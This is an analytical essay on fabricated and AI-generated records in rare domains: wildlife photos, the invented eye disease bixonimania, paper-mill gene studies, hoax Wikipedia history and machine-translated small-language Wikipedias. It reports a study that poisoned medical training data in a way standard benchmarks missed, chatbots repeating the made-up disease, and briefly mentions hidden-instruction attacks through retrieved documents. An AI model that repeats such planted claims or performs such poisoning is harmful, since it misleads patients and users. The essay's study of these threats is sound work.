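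Lees and colleagues reproduced the effect with another photograph of an epaulet oriole, from the Brazilian Amazon. They asked Gemini 3 to "make this look better" and got an almost perfect red-winged blackbird. eBird reprints both pictures in its rules on edited media. The model probably filled in the pattern it had learned best, since the red-winged blackbird is common in North America, where many people photograph birds. If so, the false record arose because one species was much better documented than another that looked similar, and it did not require any fakes in the training data.

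The damage a false record does depends on the subject. iNaturalist had no genuine record of a red-winged blackbird in central Brazil before the upload, so one false record made up 100% of the species' records there. The same picture is almost harmless as evidence of what the species looks like, because it shows the bird fairly accurately. iNaturalist also lost a genuine record of the oriole.

The location probably helped to expose this picture, since volunteers tend to look twice at a species outside its range. If the tool had turned the oriole into another common Brazilian bird, the record might still be there. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous mistakes. In a subtler example from eBird, an AI tool used to "enhance" a photograph of a Grasshopper Sparrow removed the food from the bird's bill, invented a new lower bill and added a dark stripe that the species does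 not have. eBird warns that its curators could find such a picture very hard to detect. Lees thinks edits of this kind are probably much more common than attempts to pass off a fully generated picture as a sighting.

### A tit in Scotland and a mantis in Malaysia

Fully generated animals do turn up, however. In November 2025 a picture on a Scottish birding site showed a willow tit at a bird feeder in the northeast of the country, where the species is extremely rare. The picture excited birdwatchers on social media, but Lees recognised it as a fake because the bird's feet and beak were deformed. He thought it was almost good enough to fool some ornithologists.

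A user of iNaturalist posted an AI-generated image of a dead leaf mantis, an insect camouflaged as a withered leaf, and claimed to have found it in a forest in Malaysia. Its head shape, antennae and markings matched no species known to Kris Anderson, an independent researcher who has made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, but someone with less experience could have taken it for a new species. It was the second AI-generated mantis Anderson had found there, and *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) reports that it was far more plausible than the first, which had obvious anatomical impossibilities. An earlier paper, *Synthetic Species* (Anderson, 2026), had already called for a ban on AI-generated images in the naming and classification of animals.

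Two pictures are too few to establish a trend, though better image generators will probably produce better fakes. Users of iNaturalist's forum also objected that Anderson appears to publish the journal that ran both articles. That is a reason to treat the journal's general warnings as opinion, but the fake observation is not in doubt, and iNaturalist has removed it.

### Searching for impossible sightings

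Even if nobody notices individual fakes, they might still show up as a rise in implausible sightings. Xinming Du's paper *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science* tests this for rare birds in Brazil. Du found that eBird records of rare species in ecologically implausible places rose by about 22% after the spread of AI. The harpy eagle, which depends on continuous rainforest, had no records from 2017 to 2020 in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover, but was then recorded in several of them. First records of a rare species in a municipality with little forest rose from 1,047 in those four years (262 a year) to 1,574 in the next five (315 a year). Users of iNaturalist's forum quote and criticise the paper in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*.

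The rise may be real, but it is weak evidence of fake photographs. Most eBird records need no photograph, so someone inventing a sighting would seldom have a reason to generate one. An eBird reviewer in Brazil suggested that such records come from visiting birdwatchers who start a list at their hotel and leave it running while they drive from forest to forest, so that eBird places a forest eagle in the middle of a town. The later period also begins in 2021, before most people could use a program to produce a convincing photograph of a bird, and 262 such records a year had appeared before then. To learn whether AI was involved, someone would have to find out how many of the suspicious records include a photograph and then examine those photographs.

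### How long older fakes lasted

The painted markings on the Charlton brimstone butterfly went undetected for more than half a century, from the early 1700s until some time after Linnaeus's book of 1763. Fabricius could discover the fraud because the specimen still existed in the British Museum. No one could have discovered it from the published description alone.

The Hastings Rarities, a set of British bird records from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, were harder to disprove. People presented specimens of rare birds as if collected in Britain, and many would have been the first of their species in the country, as another forum user recalls in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat*. The birds were real and only their origin was false, so a close look at one specimen would have revealed little. In 1962, when the oldest records were more than sixty years old, a statistical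 analysis helped to discredit them as a group.

A false name can last without any specimen. In 2008 a 17-year-old American invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to Wikipedia. News outlets repeated the name, as did a book from the University of Chicago Press. Wikipedia then cited one of the news articles as evidence for it. *The New Yorker* exposed the joke in 2014. The copies had made the name look well documented, although they all came from one teenager's edit.

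AI tools are only a few years old, so any AI fake that will take sixty years to expose is still unknown. This makes it misleading to compare the known AI fakes, which were exposed much faster, with the butterfly or the birds. Investigators may also have less evidence than Fabricius did. A generated mantis has no specimen to inspect, although the original file can show whether a photograph was edited, if the photographer kept it.

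### A picture for every bird

In November 2026 an independent developer released AI-made pictures of 11,064 bird species, nearly every living one, for anyone to reuse, even commercially. According to APPSO's *10亿Token开源万只假鸟，AI伪科普正在“污染”下一代的常识* (2026), scripts collected photographs from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons, arranged them in grids of nine and gave each grid to an image generator to redraw. A second AI program checked the result. The developer noticed that the generator had painted red or blue-green eyes black, merged toes into a lump and given a hummingbird the long legs of a sparrow.

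The generated pictures are probably worst for the species with the fewest good photographs. When the scripts found no good photograph of an obscure bird, they combined several incomplete ones, so more of the generated picture was made up. If a bird had five genuine photographs online, the generated picture would be one of six images, and people may copy it more often than the photographs because it is clean and free.

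The developer calls the pictures illustrations and published them with the second program's accuracy scores. But they look realistic and could lose that label as easily as the blue chick from Adobe's library did. 孔 and 王 fear that later models will learn the errors and pass them on, which is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated.

### Have models learned from the fakes?

False records can pass directly into a model. eBird states that Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sounds, is trained on the Macaulay Library. Lees and colleagues warn that manipulated images could degrade such tools, but the accounts of their commentary describe no test in which a classifier had learned something false from such images. AFP's report and Guerrero-Casado's interview also mention no test of whether chatbots or video generators have picked up invented animal behaviour.

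There have been informal attempts to fool classifiers that were already trained. In *AI generated image passed the Computer Vision test*, a user of iNaturalist's forum asked ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a plant that does not exist, and the site's classifier accepted it. Another user replied that this was no surprise. The classifier compares a picture with the species it was trained on and suggests the closest match, and it often names the right species even for a field sketch. Naming an imaginary plant does not change the classifier's parameters, so it learns nothing from the picture.

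iNaturalist would be well placed to run a proper test, since it updates its classifier every month or two. It could train one version with a known number of fakes and another without them, and compare the two on verified photographs. With only 1,400 flagged images among hundreds of millions, the overall accuracy would hardly move, so the comparison would have to look at species that barely reach the threshold of 100 photos.

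A test of whether a video generator has learned false animal behavior from fake pictures should use a prompt that doesn't mention the behavior. A generator asked for an elephant climbing a tree will probably produce one because it follows instructions. A tester could instead request "an elephant in a flood" a few hundred times, from both the generator and an older model trained before the fake pictures circulated. If elephants climbed trees in more of the newer model's videos, that would be a reason to suspect that it learned this from the fakes.

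Wrong answers alone would not show that a model had learned from fakes, because models make mistakes about obscure animals anyway. In May 2026 a camera trap in Colombia photographed a small marsupial, *Metachirus myosuros*. A general-purpose AI model identified it as *Bassariscus sumichrasti*, a mammal not known to live in Colombia, even though the researchers had given the model the photograph's location. *New study maps where AI species identification fails* (Kyoseva, 2026) describes the case without suggesting that fakes played any part. The model may have been trained on too few photographs of the marsupial.

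## What is happening to knowledge of rare diseases?

Doctors often document a very rare disease one patient at a time, in short articles called case reports, so a few false articles can make up a noticeable part of its literature. The evidence that fabrications reach chatbots' answers is also stronger for rare diseases than for animals. It comes from a researcher in Sweden who made up a disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it.

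### A disease with no patients

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, noticed that few of her students knew where language models get their data. She wanted an example they could follow from beginning to end, so she invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and put it online. She expected some filter to stop it, she says in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

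Bixonimania supposedly turns the eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light, for example from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes two blog posts and two preprints about it. Preprints are papers that researchers put online before other scientists review them. The first post appeared on the blogging site Medium in mid-March 2024, the first preprint in late April and the second on 6 May.

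The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), imitates the report of a clinical trial. Fifty people supposedly spent up to twelve hours a day near a special lamp, and after four weeks their eyelid colour had become 15% more intense. Anyone who reads it in full can tell that it is a joke. It describes the participants as "made-up" three times and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The participants have skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI, and the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green, yellow and red. According to Smithsonian magazine, at least one of the two preprints also stated that the entire paper was made up.

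Most of these clues, including the funders and the statement that the participants are made up, are missing from the abstract, which databases often display on its own. Three of the paper's nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the first blog post. A single fabricated document thus gave the impression that a small literature already existed.

Chatbots were soon repeating the claim. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Smithsonian magazine takes these answers from a report by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Nature*. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* adds that Perplexity, an AI search engine, said the condition affected one in 90,000 people. The second preprint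 doesn't contain that figure. Perplexity may have taken it from the first blog post, whose title asked how many people suffer from bixonimania, or may have made it up.

The preprints' medical style may have helped. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in which Omar and colleagues analysed 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. They found that safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

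Some answers about bixonimania were responses to questions that named it, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled out the more likely causes and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. The chatbot was therefore unlikely to suggest bixonimania first to a patient who had never heard of it.

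The claim also reached a medical journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients in India with dark circles around the eyes. Those with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day in front of screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and records that the researchers disagree. Nothing in the notice suggests that the patients were invented.

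*Nature* published its report on 7 April 2026. Three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. The server's notice, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), cites "fabricated and non-authentic content".

Bixonimania, like the elephant that climbs a tree, has no genuine records, so its local fake share was 100% from the first blog post onwards. The experiment shows that chatbots will repeat a claim nobody has contradicted. A real disease always has at least a few genuine records that contradict a fake, and the experiment did not test whether chatbots would repeat a fake over a genuine record. The chatbots' answers have since changed, but the local fake share is still 100% because the news articles that exposed the hoax are neither fabricated depictions nor records of a patient.

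### Retrieval or training?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around the web archive Common Crawl and thinks bixonimania reached the chatbots mainly through it. She also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet.

The dates fit retrieval better than training. The answers that *Nature* quoted are from April 2024, at most about six weeks after the first blog post. For training to explain them, the post would have had to enter a Common Crawl snapshot, pass the developers' filters, and be used to train a new model that was released within those weeks. Developers usually stop collecting text months before a release. A search engine can find a new page within days, and both Copilot and Perplexity relied on web search.

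The wording of the answers provides a little more evidence. Gemini linked bixonimania to blue light, which nobody could guess from the name, so it must have got this from a document or the question itself. Copilot called it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", which a chatbot could write about any unfamiliar name. Models do invent medical details without a planted source. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a test in which GPT-4o wrote six reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 citations were to works that do not exist.

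Training is a more plausible route for later answers. Smithsonian magazine suggests that ChatGPT could still point users to bixonimania in 2025, when the pages had been online long enough to enter new models' training data. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article in *Cureus* made the disease look more credible to chatbots. The article could have had this effect through either route, but she doesn't describe comparing answers from before and after it appeared.

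The two routes would be fairly easy to separate. Someone could put the same questions to a chatbot with web search switched off, or to a model whose training data ended before March 2024. Someone could also search for "bixonimania" in an open training corpus, such as the one behind the OLMo models. Because the word is new, the search would find nearly every document from which a model could have learned the name. Nobody appears to have published either test.

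*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that, for medical tools that retrieve documents, attacks made while the model is answering are often more pressing than corrupted training data. The attacks it describes use web pages and clinical notes with hidden instructions to the model, but a false paper can also reach an answer through retrieval.

NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström made the experiment public, and a Google spokesperson said that Gemini's earlier results came from an older model. No one seems to have systematically re-tested the four chatbots, so it is unclear whether any of them would still suggest bixonimania when given a list of symptoms. Correct answers to questions that name the disease would not settle this, because a web search for the name now finds articles about the hoax, and newer models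 have probably trained on them. The chatbots' answers changed after a report in *Nature* and coverage around the world, and a false paper about a real rare disease would be unlikely to get as much attention.

### False information in a training corpus

There is direct evidence that false medical text in training can change a model's answers. In January 2025 a team around the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann published an experiment on this in *Nature Medicine*, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where he works. The researchers, listed as Alber, Yang and colleagues, added false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ.

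*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the false material made up 0.001% of the training data, and that harmful answers became 4.8% more frequent in response to adversarial prompts, which try to provoke them. That is a modest increase, but it came from very little text. In a corpus of 100 billion words, 0.001% is a million words, or about ten novels.

The corrupted models did as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have known that anything was wrong. General tests cover many subjects and may contain few questions related to the false material.

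The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, so it doesn't show how common the falsehoods were among texts on the same subject. If all of those million words were about one disease, they would make up 1% of the text about it if the corpus also contained 99 million genuine words on the disease, but 99% if it contained only 10,000. To outnumber those 10,000 genuine words, somebody would need only slightly more than 10,000 false ones, about a hundredth of the proportion that Alber and colleagues used. This doesn't establish whether a model would learn anything from so little text.

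Alber and colleagues also developed a way to screen a model's answers using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program compares the claims in an answer with these links and flags any it cannot match. The screening caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful.

Such a screen would probably have flagged bixonimania, because a disease nobody has heard of should have no links in the graph. But a newly discovered disease would have none either, and true claims about known rare diseases may also be missing. False alarms are therefore likely to be more frequent for rare diseases than for common ones, though the reported figures don't separate the two. A graph built from published papers could also contain claims from fabricated ones.

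### Fabricated papers about patients and genes

Journals also publish fabricated papers that nobody submitted as an experiment. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a report of a healthy young man with his heart in his abdomen. People who look for research fraud believed the images came from a 2015 April Fools' paper about "Tin Man syndrome". The author has since admitted that the report was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. The journal retracted it in August 2025, along with five other papers that shared authors with it. No other paper had cited any of the six.

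Retraction Watch (2025) lists the other five, whose titles concern real conditions, such as an abnormal aorta in a patient with tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect. The retractions do not prove that the patients were invented, and readers cannot easily check because hospital records are confidential.

There are far more suspect papers on human genes. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher in Sydney, and her colleagues did much of the work of counting some of them. They suspect paper mills, businesses that sell finished manuscripts or places on the list of authors. In 2017 Byrne and Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist, described strikingly similar papers about the effects of silencing single genes in cancer cells. According to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, the retraction notice for one of these papers said that a biotechnology company had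 done the experiments. A paper mill can probably reuse a text by changing the names of the gene and the cancer, and a little-studied gene has few experts who would notice.

These papers list short DNA or RNA sequences that the researchers supposedly used to silence or measure a gene. Nobody can tell by eye which gene a sequence belongs to, so Byrne's team uses a program that extracts the sequences from an article, looks them up in a genetic database and flags any that don't match the article's description. The team then checks the flagged articles by hand.

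In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) applied this method to more than 11,700 articles and found 712 with at least one wrong sequence. The share of articles with errors differed greatly between the groups they screened.

| Articles screened | Number | With a wrong sequence |
|---|---|---|
| On silencing one of 17 selected genes | 174 | 75 (43%) |
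| On *miR-145*, a gene for a small regulatory RNA | 50 | 31 (62%) |
| On two cancer drugs, cisplatin and gemcitabine | 100 | 51 (51%) |
| All original articles in two journals over several years | about 11,400 | 564 (about 5%) |

The 17 genes come closest to a rare domain, with a median of eight articles each. All three articles on the gene *PP4R1* had a wrong sequence, as did five of the six on *TPD52L2*, but only one of the eight on *ADAM8*. An average over the whole group would hide these differences.

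The 43% is not a local fake share, however. Park and colleagues chose most of the 17 genes because suspicious articles about them had already turned up, and they screened only articles of one type, not everything written about each gene. A wrong sequence can also be an honest mistake. *Verification of nucleotide sequence reagent identities in original publications* found one or more in 21 of 42 papers from the cancer journal *Oncogene*. Those papers listed a median of 20 sequences each, and only 4% of all the sequences were wrong. If errors occurred at random at that rate, the share of papers with at least one among 20 sequences would be

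1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%,

so the observed 50% needs no fraud to explain it. The articles on the 17 genes listed a median of only six sequences, for which the same calculation gives about 22%, or half of what Park and colleagues found.

The repetition of one mistake is stronger evidence that something was wrong. An experiment that silences a gene needs a control, a sequence that should affect no gene. Of the 75 problem articles on the 17 genes, 31 used the same control sequence or a close variant, which would be expected to silence *TPD52L2*. A paper mill that reused text would produce this kind of repeated error, but a supplier who sold a mislabelled product to many laboratories could also have caused it. Either way, the comparison in these experiments was unreliable. Only 13 of the 75 articles carried a retraction, correction or expression of concern.

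Refuting a single doubtful paper can take a new study. *Dux Is Dispensable for Skeletal Muscle Regeneration* describes how researchers doubted a published claim about the gene *Dux* in muscle repair, raised their concerns twice with the editors, who ignored them, and then did the experiments themselves. They found the gene inactive in the muscles of mice, including mice with muscular dystrophy, and concluded that it is unlikely to play a significant role there. Until someone publishes such a result, a model that looks up the gene may find only the original claim.

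Figures for medicine as a whole are much lower than those for selected genes. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites estimates that paper mills produce 1.5% to 5% of the world's scientific literature. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* found 299 reviews that relied on paper-mill articles in a collection of 200,000 articles, or 0.15%. These reviews cited articles that journals had already retracted, so the true number is probably higher. Even with low overall figures, most papers on a particular gene could still be fabricated.

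### What nobody has measured

No one appears to have measured how much of the material on a real rare disease is fabricated. The suspect gene papers mostly describe cancer cells in laboratories, and bixonimania is an invented disease, so there are no genuine claims about it to compare with the false ones.

Fake case reports would be harder to count than fake pictures of peachicks. An expert can recognise many fake peachicks by sight, but a competent fake case report may contain no visible mistake, and only the hospital can confirm that the patient existed. Reports from closed hospitals or from decades ago would often be impossible to classify, so the estimated share of fake reports would have a wide range.

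There also seems to be no published test of how fabricated documents in a model's training corpus change its answers about real rare diseases. Alber and colleagues compared models before and after contamination, but their reported results concern harmful medical answers in general. Other researchers have tested for a different kind of damage, in which training on AI-generated clinical data makes rare findings disappear.

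Researchers could test directly how many false documents it takes to displace a model's correct answer, for example about the only drug that works for a disease. They could start with an open corpus and ten rare diseases, each with a known number of genuine documents, and add different amounts of false text about each disease to copies of the corpus. They would then train a model on each copy and ask specialists to mark its answers.

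The false documents would have to stay offline. Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to keep her experiment as harmless as possible, and the disease she invented only turned the eyelids pink. But an invented treatment for a real disease could injure a patient who found and tried it.

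## What is happening in obscure history and small languages?

The second paper on bixonimania was online for 23 months. Invented episodes of medieval Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for up to ten years, and their author wrote them all before ChatGPT existed.

### A silver mine that never existed

Yifan, a Chinese fantasy novelist, was looking for ideas on Chinese Wikipedia when he came across a fictitious silver mine at Kashin in Russia. Some 30,000 slaves and 10,000 freedmen had supposedly worked there, and the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow had supposedly fought over it in a series of wars between 1305 and 1485. The town of Kashin and the rivalry between Tver and Moscow are real. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that a contributor known as Zhemao had created 206 articles and added to hundreds more, writing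 several million words of invented history.

Zhemao began in 2010 with stories about Heshen, a corrupt official of the Qing dynasty, and turned to Russia in 2012. She could not read Russian, so she ran Russian sources through machine translation and made up whatever she couldn't follow. She explained in her apology that "in order to tell a lie, you must tell more lies," and she went on to write more articles to fill the gaps left by the first ones.

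Few Chinese readers know enough about medieval Tver to notice a mistake, and checking an article meant reading sources in Russian. Some of the cited sources, such as a Chinese translation of a 29-volume Russian history, did not exist. Wikipedia's volunteers usually checked that an article cited something and was not plagiarised, but they seldom checked whether an obscure book supported the text. Anyone who looked up a footnote on medieval mining would have found a paper about automated mining in the twenty-first century.

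The articles also supported one another. A reader who doubted the mine could find separate articles on the wars over it and the people involved. Zhemao used at least four accounts to vouch for her own work, and on one of them she posed as a doctoral student at Peking University. Another editor gave her an award for her work in early 2022. Yifan grew suspicious only when he saw that the Russian articles on the same subjects were shorter than the Chinese ones or missing. He published his findings in June 2022.

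Volunteers had deleted most of Zhemao's articles by 17 June, but they also had to review her edits to other articles, where she had mixed fiction with real events. Sixth Tone at first described Kashin, a real town, as fictional. It learned that the town exists by reading a Russian news site through Google Translate.

Any training corpus that includes a copy of Chinese Wikipedia from shortly before the deletions probably still contains the mine. The mine's local fake share in Chinese was 100%, and it was a coherent error because the articles agreed with each other. Nobody appears to have tested whether chatbots learned it. As with bixonimania, news reports about the hoax make a direct question uninformative, so a better test would be to ask about a minor battle that appeared in one of the deleted articles but in none of the reports.

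A language model can generate several million words in a day, so a hoax of this size no longer needs such a dedicated author.

### Famous pictures and little-known people

In September 2023, Google's first result for "tank man" was an AI-generated selfie of the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. 404 Media's *First Google Search Result for Tiananmen Square “Tank Man” Is AI Generated* (2023) traced the picture to a six-month-old post in a Reddit forum for pictures made with Midjourney. Google removed it after 404 Media asked about it.

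404 Media's *Google Serves AI Slop as Top Result* describes a similar case. A search for the painter Hieronymus Bosch showed an AI version of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*, taken from a blog, before the real painting and at a larger size.

Neither subject is a rare field of knowledge, since the web holds many copies of both originals. The AI pictures appeared first only because of how Google ranked them. Such mistakes tend to be short-lived because millions of people know the originals.

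Few people know the faces of ordinary Holocaust victims. Someone sent to a concentration camp may have left one photograph or none, so a single fake can equal or outnumber the genuine pictures. *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, an August 2026 fact-check by Summers, describes Facebook spammers who post AI-generated portraits of people sent to the camps, including Australian survivors, with stories full of errors.

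Early in 2026 the network Digital History and Memory called on social media platforms in an open letter to act against AI falsifications of the Holocaust. It argued that every such post undermines the credibility of memorials, archives and museums. Staff at memorials can often report only single cases because they have no time to go through the mass of posts. Possin (2026), in *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, collected 100 such posts between early June and early August 2026, with a focus on the Neuengamme camp in Hamburg. This collection can show what the fakes depict, but not what share of all posts about Neuengamme are fake. Nobody seems to have counted AI-made history videos either, so the evidence on historical pictures and videos is limited to examples.

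Meanwhile, the number of genuine records is growing. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) says that digitisation has made more high-quality information about genocides available than ever before, and that the difficulty is getting it to the public. If only one photograph of a person is known, a second from a newly scanned archive would shift the balance between genuine and fake images as much as one fake does. Money may also be less of an obstacle now, since Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen* reports that Google and Germany's culture commissioner, Wolfram Weimer, are supporting protection against AI falsifications of history.

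### Wikipedias with hardly any native writers

Small languages are the clearest reported case of genuine text being outnumbered. In September 2025, volunteers who work on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated for MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Inuit language spoken in Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained passages produced this way.

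The African figures are impressions from people who know these editions well, not systematic counts, and some are above 50% and some below. The Inuktitut figure includes pages that are only partly machine-made, so the share of machine-made words could be a good deal lower.

A machine translation can be accurate about its topic and still be a fabricated example of the language. An article about the Moon in garbled Inuktitut may give the right distance to the Moon, but no speaker ever produced its sentences. For a model that is supposed to learn Inuktitut from the article, the fabricated sentences are a more serious problem than an error about the Moon would be.

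Greenlandic Wikipedia no longer exists as a separate edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the reasons a member of Wikipedia's Language Committee gave on 12 September 2025 for accepting a proposal to close it. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had filled the edition with text from experimental translation programs and later from AI tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. The only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic, kept deleting such text but could not write an encyclopedia alone. The committee decided to move whatever was worth keeping to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

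Closing the edition stops new nonsense from appearing there, but it does not remove the old articles from corpora that developers have already collected.

### Why Wikipedia counts for so much

For many small languages, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, 2024), though it is only a small part of the English text that models learn from. A few thousand bad articles can therefore be a large part of all the text a model learns from in a small language.

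Wikipedia also affects which other pages enter a corpus. A widely used program that sorts Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia. If the articles in a small language are garbled, such a program could learn to identify garbled text as that language, and then discard pages by real speakers because they look different. Some developers also treat Wikipedia as a standard of good writing and keep the web pages that most resemble it.

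The result could be a loop. Someone who doesn't speak Greenlandic publishes a machine translation on Wikipedia, the developers of a translation program collect the article as Greenlandic text, and the program's next version learns from the previous version's mistakes. Each step is plausible, but nobody appears to have traced a particular error through the whole loop.

Tatariya and colleagues checked every edition of Wikipedia except the English one, about 340 in all. They removed characters from writing systems that the language does not use, then identical articles, and then nearly identical ones. This eliminated 29% of all articles but only 12% of the characters, since many of the duplicates were short. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles when identical ones were removed. Many of these consisted of the single word *Ìtokasí*, "reference". In the Dagbani edition, 48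 articles on different places in Ghana had the same text.

These percentages do not measure machine translation. The program could detect text in the wrong script, such as an Assamese article on Alexander Fleming that was mostly copied from the English one. It would miss an English passage or a bad translation in a Yorùbá article, because Yorùbá and English both use Latin letters. Repetitive articles can also be accurate. Bots, programs that fill in a template from a database, wrote an estimated 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines.

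Not every small language has a poor Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 of the languages with the least data in their best group, probably because dedicated volunteers maintain those editions.

### What models learn from poor text

To test whether the removed text had been useful, Tatariya and colleagues trained small language models from scratch in 50 languages, once on the full Wikipedia and once on the cleaned version. In most languages, the models' scores at sorting sentences by topic changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models had gained little from the removed text. When the researchers instead removed the same amount of text at random, the models did substantially worse on average, which supports this reading.

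Cebuano improved by 12% after the cleaning removed most of its bot-written articles. Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, got worse, losing 0.12. Its edition was also full of near-duplicates, but it had only 13,000 articles, compared with six million in Cebuano, and the cleaning removed more than half of them. With so little text to learn from, the model apparently did better with the repetitive articles than without them.

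However, the same cleaning raised the score for Acehnese by 0.08 when the researchers continued training a model already trained on many other languages, instead of starting from scratch. Poor text may therefore be worth keeping only when a model has not already been trained on other languages, although results for one language are weak evidence.

Other researchers found that the origin of the text mattered more. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, cites an earlier experiment in which models trained on bot-written or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on articles written by people. Template translation fills the same sentence pattern with different names and numbers, so it produces many articles with little variety.

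None of these tests shows whether a model can write the language correctly. Sorting sentences by topic requires recognising a few important words, and a model could learn to do that from text with terrible grammar. Testing its writing would require asking it to write in Acehnese or Inuktitut and having native speakers mark the results, ideally for several versions trained on different mixtures of genuine and machine-translated text. No such experiment appears to have been published for the editions that MIT Technology Review described.

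### Would model collapse hit small languages first?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that model collapse would affect small languages early, because it removes rare forms first and a small language is itself rare in a corpus of many languages.

Adding genuine text could prevent this, but it is expensive. The paper cites an estimate that paying people even modest wages for the text in a training corpus would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. It also cites a theoretical model in which cutting a model's error by 90% takes ten times as much data if all the data is genuine, but a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. A community that cannot afford genuine text may publish AI text in its own language to remain visible in the corpus.

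For rare domains, the most important part of the argument is the share of text that AI wrote. AI text is so cheap that the amount a language's speakers produce may depend mainly on how many of them there are, while the amount of genuine text online depends on money and internet access. Suppose two languages have ten million speakers each, and each group publishes a million AI-written documents. If the first language has 99 million genuine documents and the second has one million, AI text makes up 1% of documents in the first and 50% in the second.

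Jarvis and colleagues concede that if AI text grows in proportion to genuine text everywhere, all languages will have about the same share of it, and the largest ones might even suffer first. Existing measurements do not show a higher share of AI text in small languages. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on pages without English than on English-only pages, though a detector built to recognise chatbot text may miss machine translation.

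The paper's demonstration is weak. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to score how unpredictable sentences were in several languages. When they added sentences generated by GPT-2, the languages became more alike by this measure, and the smaller ones supposedly shifted most. But any model's own sentences are relatively predictable to it, so adding them should lower the scores in every language. The caption lists Swedish and Polish as the worst affected, though neither is a low-resource language by most standards. It also gives different sample sizes from the main text. Jarvis and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and they complain that most experiments on collapse have used theoretical models or well-resourced languages.

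Vanmassenhove (2026) makes a related argument in *Losing our Tail, Again*, warning that languages could lose grammatical features and cultural nuance as machine-translated text returns to the training data. This, too, is a position paper, and it draws on other people's experiments.

### An effect of about 1% in English

The best measurement of AI's influence on Wikipedia is much less alarming. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated an effect of about 1% on English articles in some categories by January 2025. They compared word frequencies over time, because language models overuse words such as "crucial" and "additionally". For a single word the estimate is

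(*d* − *b*) / (*b* × *r*),

where *b* is how often the word occurred before language models, *d* is how often it occurs now, and *r* is the proportion by which its use rises when a model revises the text. Suppose that a word used to occur 1,000 times per million words, and that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, would increase this to 1,500, so that *r* is 0.5. If the word now occurs 1,005 times, the estimate is 5/500, or 1%. Huang and colleagues combined many words in this way and subtracted the trend that had already existed before 2023. Different sets of words gave somewhat different results.

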